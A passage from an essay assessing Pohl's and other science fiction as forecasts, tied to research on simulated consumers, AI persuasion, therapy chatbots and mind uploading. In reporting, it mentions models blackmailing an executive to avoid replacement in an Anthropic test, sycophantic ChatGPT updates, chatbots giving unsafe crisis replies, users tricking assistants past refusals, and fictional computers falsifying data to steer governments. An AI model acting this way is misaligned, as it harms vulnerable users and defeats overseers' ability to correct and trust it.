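Brin's dates exclude the best-known earlier example. In Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe", which *Astounding* published in March 1946, homes have "logics", machines with keyboards and screens that connect to large data stores called tanks. People use them to make video calls, watch programmes, check the weather and get help with homework. According to *A Logic Named Joe*, a set of university notes on the story, the logics do some of their own processing, which makes them closer to personal computers than the joymaker is.

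Leinster also considered the consequences. A faulty logic, Joe, bypasses the censorship circuits and tells anyone who asks how to rob a bank or commit a perfect murder. The Computer History Museum relates this to arguments over who should control information on the internet. It even more closely matches a problem with AI assistants, which developers train to refuse such requests but users keep finding ways to trick. Leinster got the hardware wrong, as his logics run on relays, the slow mechanical switches of telephone exchanges. But he anticipated the household computer and one of its dangers nearly 20 years before Pohl's serial.

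The idea of a portable telephone was older still. In 1919 the British cartoonist W. K. Haselden drew people whose pocket telephones ring at the worst moments. According to a forum post, *Predictive failures of science fiction*, a character in Robert Heinlein's "Blowups Happen" (1940) leaves his pocketphone at the hotel so that the office can't call him. Heinlein used the joke again in *Space Cadet* (1948). In a scene Max Gladstone describes, a new student takes a call from his father, and another says he packs his phone in his suitcase so that he can't hear it ring. Pocket computers had already appeared in Asimov's "The Feeling of Power" (1958), where people rely on them so much that they have forgotten how to do arithmetic.

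None of these is a joymaker. Leinster's machines are fixed in the home, Heinlein's phones only make calls and Asimov's computers only calculate. Brin's second claim therefore holds if it refers to the combination of features rather than to each one. The combination matters because someone who can shop and pay through a telephone can go bankrupt using it in a way that calls alone would not allow.

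Brin also called the book "nearly forgotten", and he may have been right about that too. SF Encyclopedia ranks it among Pohl's less successful early solo novels, though it credits the book with predicting a "multi-function, Computer-linked mobile phone". A writer at Centauri Dreams asked whether anyone had foreseen desktop computers or networked mobile devices, and named only Leinster as an exception.

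## Machine therapists and stored minds: from 1955 to the present

Pohl returned to the subject of advertising in "The Tunnel Under the World" (1955), but the story's central invention is a way of copying human minds into machines. Guy Burckhardt, an office worker in a town called Tylerton, wakes on June 15 from a dream of an explosion and spends the day seeing advertisements for brands he has never heard of. The next morning is June 15 again, and almost nobody remembers living through it before.

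The explosion was real, an accident at a chemical plant that killed 21,000 people. A businessman named Dorchin copied what he could of their minds into tiny robots, which live in a model of the town on a table top. Each day his staff try a new campaign on the robots and count how many respond, and each midnight they erase the robots' memory of it. Dorchin can therefore test every campaign on the same people without the earlier ones influencing them, which no ordinary market researcher can do. The method also saves money, and Burckhardt works out that if a hundred large firms each cut their advertising budgets by a tenth, they would together save $200 million to $300 million a year.

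Burckhardt finds a report that gives the forecasts an 80 percent chance of coming within half of one percent of the actual result. That would be realistic for a random sample of 21,000 people. If half the country bought a product, the share of buyers in such a sample would fall within half a percentage point of the national share about 85 percent of the time. But one town is not a random sample, so Dorchin's accuracy depends on Tylerton being as typical of America as he believes.

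### Simulated customers

Market researchers now test products on language models that act as consumers. In October 2025 Benjamin Maier and colleagues published a test of this method based on 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human responses. They gave a model a consumer's age, income and other details, showed it a product idea and asked how likely that person was to buy. When they asked for a rating from 1 to 5, the model gave ratings near the middle far too often. They then had it answer in words and used software to measure how closely each answer resembled sample statements for the five ratings. With this approach the model reached about 90 percent of the agreement expected between two rounds of the human survey.

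Like the people of Tylerton, each simulated consumer starts with no memory of earlier tests. But the people in Maier's surveys only said what they would buy, whereas Dorchin counts sales.

Maier's consumers were types rather than copies of particular people, and copying individuals works much less well. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" by giving a language model the answers that real Americans had given to hundreds of questions. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. The correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A simulated crowd can still be useful if the individual errors cancel out, but each of Dorchin's robots is supposed to be a particular dead townsperson.

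Near the end, one of Dorchin's robots asks whether Dorchin will stop at selling goods once he finds "the master words that make people act". The story ends on another June 15, as a loudspeaker tells Burckhardt how to vote. In December 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported an experiment in which 19 language models discussed politics with nearly 77,000 British adults. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the methods that worked best also tended to make its claims less accurate. The models persuaded people mainly by supplying a great deal of information, some of it false, and the researchers found no master words.

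### Sigfrid von Shrink

Pohl's best-known thinking machine is the psychoanalyst in *Gateway* (1977). Robinette Broadhead has made a fortune by travelling in a spaceship that the Heechee, a vanished alien species, left behind. He is miserable, though, and gets therapy from a computer program he calls Sigfrid von Shrink. Their sessions cover, among other things, Broadhead's years in the food mines, his mother's death for lack of medical care, and Klara, the woman he loved on the Gateway asteroid (Brown, 2019, *Frederik Pohl's Masterpiece*).

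Sigfrid asks Broadhead to say whatever comes into his head, and follows up the dreams, jokes and slips that Broadhead would rather drop. According to the user-written site TV Tropes, Sigfrid knows several schools of psychology but seems to spend most of his time on dreams. Broadhead lies, sulks and changes the subject. His lover S. Ya. Lavorovna, a computer expert, eventually gives him a command that overrides the program and lets him give Sigfrid orders, but this doesn't make him any happier.

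In the last session Broadhead faces the memory he has repressed, that he escaped from a black hole in a manoeuvre that left Klara and the rest of the crew behind. Time passes so slowly near the black hole that she will still be alive when he dies, and he expects her to go on thinking he betrayed her. Therapy can't change that, but he can now feel grief and guilt without hiding from them. When he asks whether Sigfrid calls this living, Sigfrid says yes, exactly, and that in a hypothetical sense he envies it.

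In August 1977, *Galaxy* printed a final chapter that Pohl had cut, with his postscript. In the chapter, Broadhead wonders whether Sigfrid's feelings are real or a "crazy electronic fantasy", plans to ask S. Ya., and hopes to start healing Sigfrid in return. Pohl wrote in the postscript that Sigfrid came to seem so important that he considered ending the novel as the program's story. He explained at length how he built the novel's world, but did not suggest that such therapists were coming.

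Critics have not read it as a forecast either. Kirkus Reviews thought in 1977 that Pohl was moving away from predicting the fate of civilisation and towards "the imaginative shaping of inner events". *The Gateway Games of Legend (Preceded by the Legend of Gateway)*, a history of the computer games based on the book, considers the therapy typical of the 1970s, when everyone seemed to be seeing an analyst. According to Brown, Pohl called the book his best work, partly because it was so personal.

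### The program that came first

Eleven years earlier, in January 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT had published ELIZA, a program that ran on the same time-sharing system that had inspired the joymaker. Its most famous script imitated a therapist who mostly turns patients' remarks into questions.

ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one and fitted part of the sentence into a stock reply, changing "my" to "your" and "I" to "you". If a user mentioned her brother, the reply might be a request to say more about her family. If ELIZA found no keyword, it replied with something like "please go on" or returned to an earlier remark. Weizenbaum chose the role of a therapist because a therapist can ask a patient to talk about boats without seeming to know nothing about them. Brown similarly observes, in discussing Sigfrid, that human psychologists can seem robotic to their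 patients.

Weizenbaum was disturbed by how seriously people took the program. His secretary, who knew how it worked, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Also in 1966, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues suggested that a computer could one day treat several hundred patients an hour. The machine therapist was therefore a serious proposal a decade before Pohl's novel. Pohl may have known about ELIZA, since he had followed the MIT project, but he does not mention it in his postscript.

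Sigfrid is far more capable than ELIZA. He remembers earlier sessions, notices contradictions and works towards a goal. Language models made the first two abilities possible in ordinary products, whereas Reactor's *Absentee aliens* (2011) notes that Pohl put his self-aware program on a supercooled mainframe.

### Does a therapy chatbot work?

In March 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth published a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot trained on therapy conversations their team had written. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half could use Therabot for four weeks, and the other half went on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point scale had fallen after four weeks by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 without it, and after eight weeks by 7.9 and 4.2. Anxiety and worries about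 eating and weight also improved more with the chatbot.

These are large effects, but the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so it can't show whether Therabot is as good as a human therapist. People who get a new treatment also tend to report improvement because they expect it. Staff also read Therabot's messages and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct unsuitable replies.

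Most people who confide in a chatbot have nobody checking the replies. Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford (2025) tested how several chatbots responded to signs of a mental health crisis. In one test message, the writer had just lost a job and asked about tall bridges in New York. A chatbot sold for therapy replied with the height of a bridge. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility.

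The scale of the problem is clearer than its causes. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The figure doesn't show that the chatbot made anyone worse, since some users may have turned to it because they were already in danger. A four-week experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI has a similar limit. Among its 981 participants, the heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it.

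Sigfrid's most useful quality is that he keeps pressing Broadhead when he is evasive, and Broadhead needs a secret command to get his own way. Commercial chatbots have often been too agreeable by comparison. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

Sigfrid would now be illegal in Illinois. A state law that took effect in August 2025 bars anyone from offering AI therapy to the public and bars licensed therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions or talk to clients as a therapist, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada passed a similar ban in June 2025. These laws do little about general-purpose assistants, because people can discuss their troubles with a chatbot that isn't marketed as a therapist. California instead requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal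 thoughts, under a rule in effect since January 2026.

Many people use chatbots this way. Ryan McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 and reported in November 2025 that 13 percent had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, which would be about 5.4 million people nationally. Common Sense Media found that 72 percent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. OpenAI's researchers classed only 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages as being about relationships or personal reflection, but at 2.6 billion messages a day that is nearly 50 million.

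### The Dead Men and the stored Broadhead

Pohl came back to copied minds in the sequels. In *Beyond the Blue Event Horizon* (1980), a boy named Wan grows up alone among Heechee machines, with only the "Dead Men" to talk to, human prospectors whose minds the machines have recorded badly. Each is stuck on one subject. Henrietta breaks off from astrophysics to complain about her husband's affair, and a student of literature lectures on a poem whether or not anyone is listening. Tiny Jim makes up anecdotes and backs his advice with absurdly exact statistics. Pohl was describing a damaged human mind, though Tiny Jim now sounds like a chatbot inventing facts.

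Human engineers later learn to store minds properly. In *Heechee Rendezvous* (1984) Broadhead dies, and S. Ya., now his wife, has his mind copied into a computer. He narrates *The Annals of the Heechee* (1987) from there. Stored people can do a great deal in milliseconds, so they find talking to living people painfully slow. For example, a two-second pause would feel like more than half an hour to a mind running 1,000 times faster than ours.

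The novels give no simple answer on whether the copy is the same person. Broadhead has the dead man's memories, loves and guilt, and other people treat him as Broadhead, but he worries about whether he is real. The third sequel makes the question harder because S. Ya. has herself copied while she is still alive. If having her memories and personality is enough to be S. Ya., there are now two of her, and they will grow apart as their experiences differ. The philosopher Derek Parfit used cases like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to argue that what matters in survival is that a person's psychology continues, even if the person who continues is not strictly the same one. Pohl had already raised the problem in 1955 in "The Tunnel Under the World", in which a factory runs on a dozen copies of one chemist.

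Pohl also discussed the subject outside fiction, in *Souls in Silicon* (1993), written with the roboticist Hans Moravec. They called computers "a more hopeful place to store intelligence" than a brain that loses cells every day. They put a typical computer of the time at about the level of a housefly, but pointed to a millionfold improvement between 1940 and 1980. That is a doubling roughly every two years. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, which is a little over 19 doublings. If neuron count is a fair measure of brainpower, the same pace would take computers from a fly's level to a human's by the early 2030s.

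### How close is mind copying?

Computers have become fast enough to make that trend look reasonable, but to copy a person, scientists would also have to record how the neurons connect, how strong each connection is and how it changes with experience. In October 2025 researchers published a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons. The human brain has some 86 billion, about half a million times as many.

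A brain map can already support simple predictions. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned an earlier map of a fly's brain into a computer model. When they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons would respond, including those that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. The model could not learn, and nobody could read an individual fly's memories from it.

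Work on mammals covers much smaller parts of the brain. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 84,000 neurons and 523 million connections. The team had recorded many of those neurons while the mouse watched films, and trained a model that could predict their responses to new films. To make the map, the team cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices, so this method could copy the mind only of someone already dead, as in most of Pohl's stories.

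Pohl's stored people also live faster than people with bodies, but real brain simulations run slower than the brains they model. In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku needed 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The simulation reproduced the cortex's general structure, but not the memories of any particular mouse.

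### The computers in "Man Plus"

In *Man Plus* (1976), which Pohl published just before *Gateway* began running in *Galaxy*, computers guide people without their knowledge. With nuclear war approaching, the American government rebuilds an astronaut, Roger Torraway, as a cyborg that can live on Mars. Computer projections show that the project will make war less likely. At the end, the narrator turns out to be the world's networked computers, which have become conscious and have falsified the projections. A war would destroy them along with humanity, so they want a colony on Mars where they can survive. They then discover that something unknown has been tampering with their data.

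Nothing suggests that Pohl meant this as a forecast. The secret network is a plot twist, and the last discovery makes it more of a puzzle than a warning. Still, he chose a plausible method. His computers don't need a robot army because governments already rely on their advice.

Some AI models have shown the motive in tests. In June 2025 Anthropic described an experiment in which models handled a fictional company's email and learned that an executive planned to replace them. Models from several developers often tried to blackmail him, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 percent of runs of one version. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options. The experiment shows that a model can act to avoid replacement, but it is not evidence that computers are secretly coordinating to steer a government.

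### Verdict on the four ideas

The simulated town is the most impressive of these inventions. Pohl exaggerated a real trend, testing advertisements by experiment, and saw why companies would want artificial customers. The trend grew, and companies got artificial customers about 70 years later, through different technology. He was wrong about how faithful the copies would need to be for businesses to find them useful.

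Pohl deserves less credit for the idea of Sigfrid, a machine therapist, because ELIZA and Colby's proposal came first. He was better on the relationship between patient and machine, especially the patient's wish to control a therapist he also depends on. He did not foresee that most people would take their troubles to general-purpose chatbots with no clinician involved.

Stored minds remain fiction, and the novels give no date for their arrival. *Man Plus* is the weakest prediction and the hardest to disprove, because a conspiracy of computers as successful as the one in the novel would leave no evidence.
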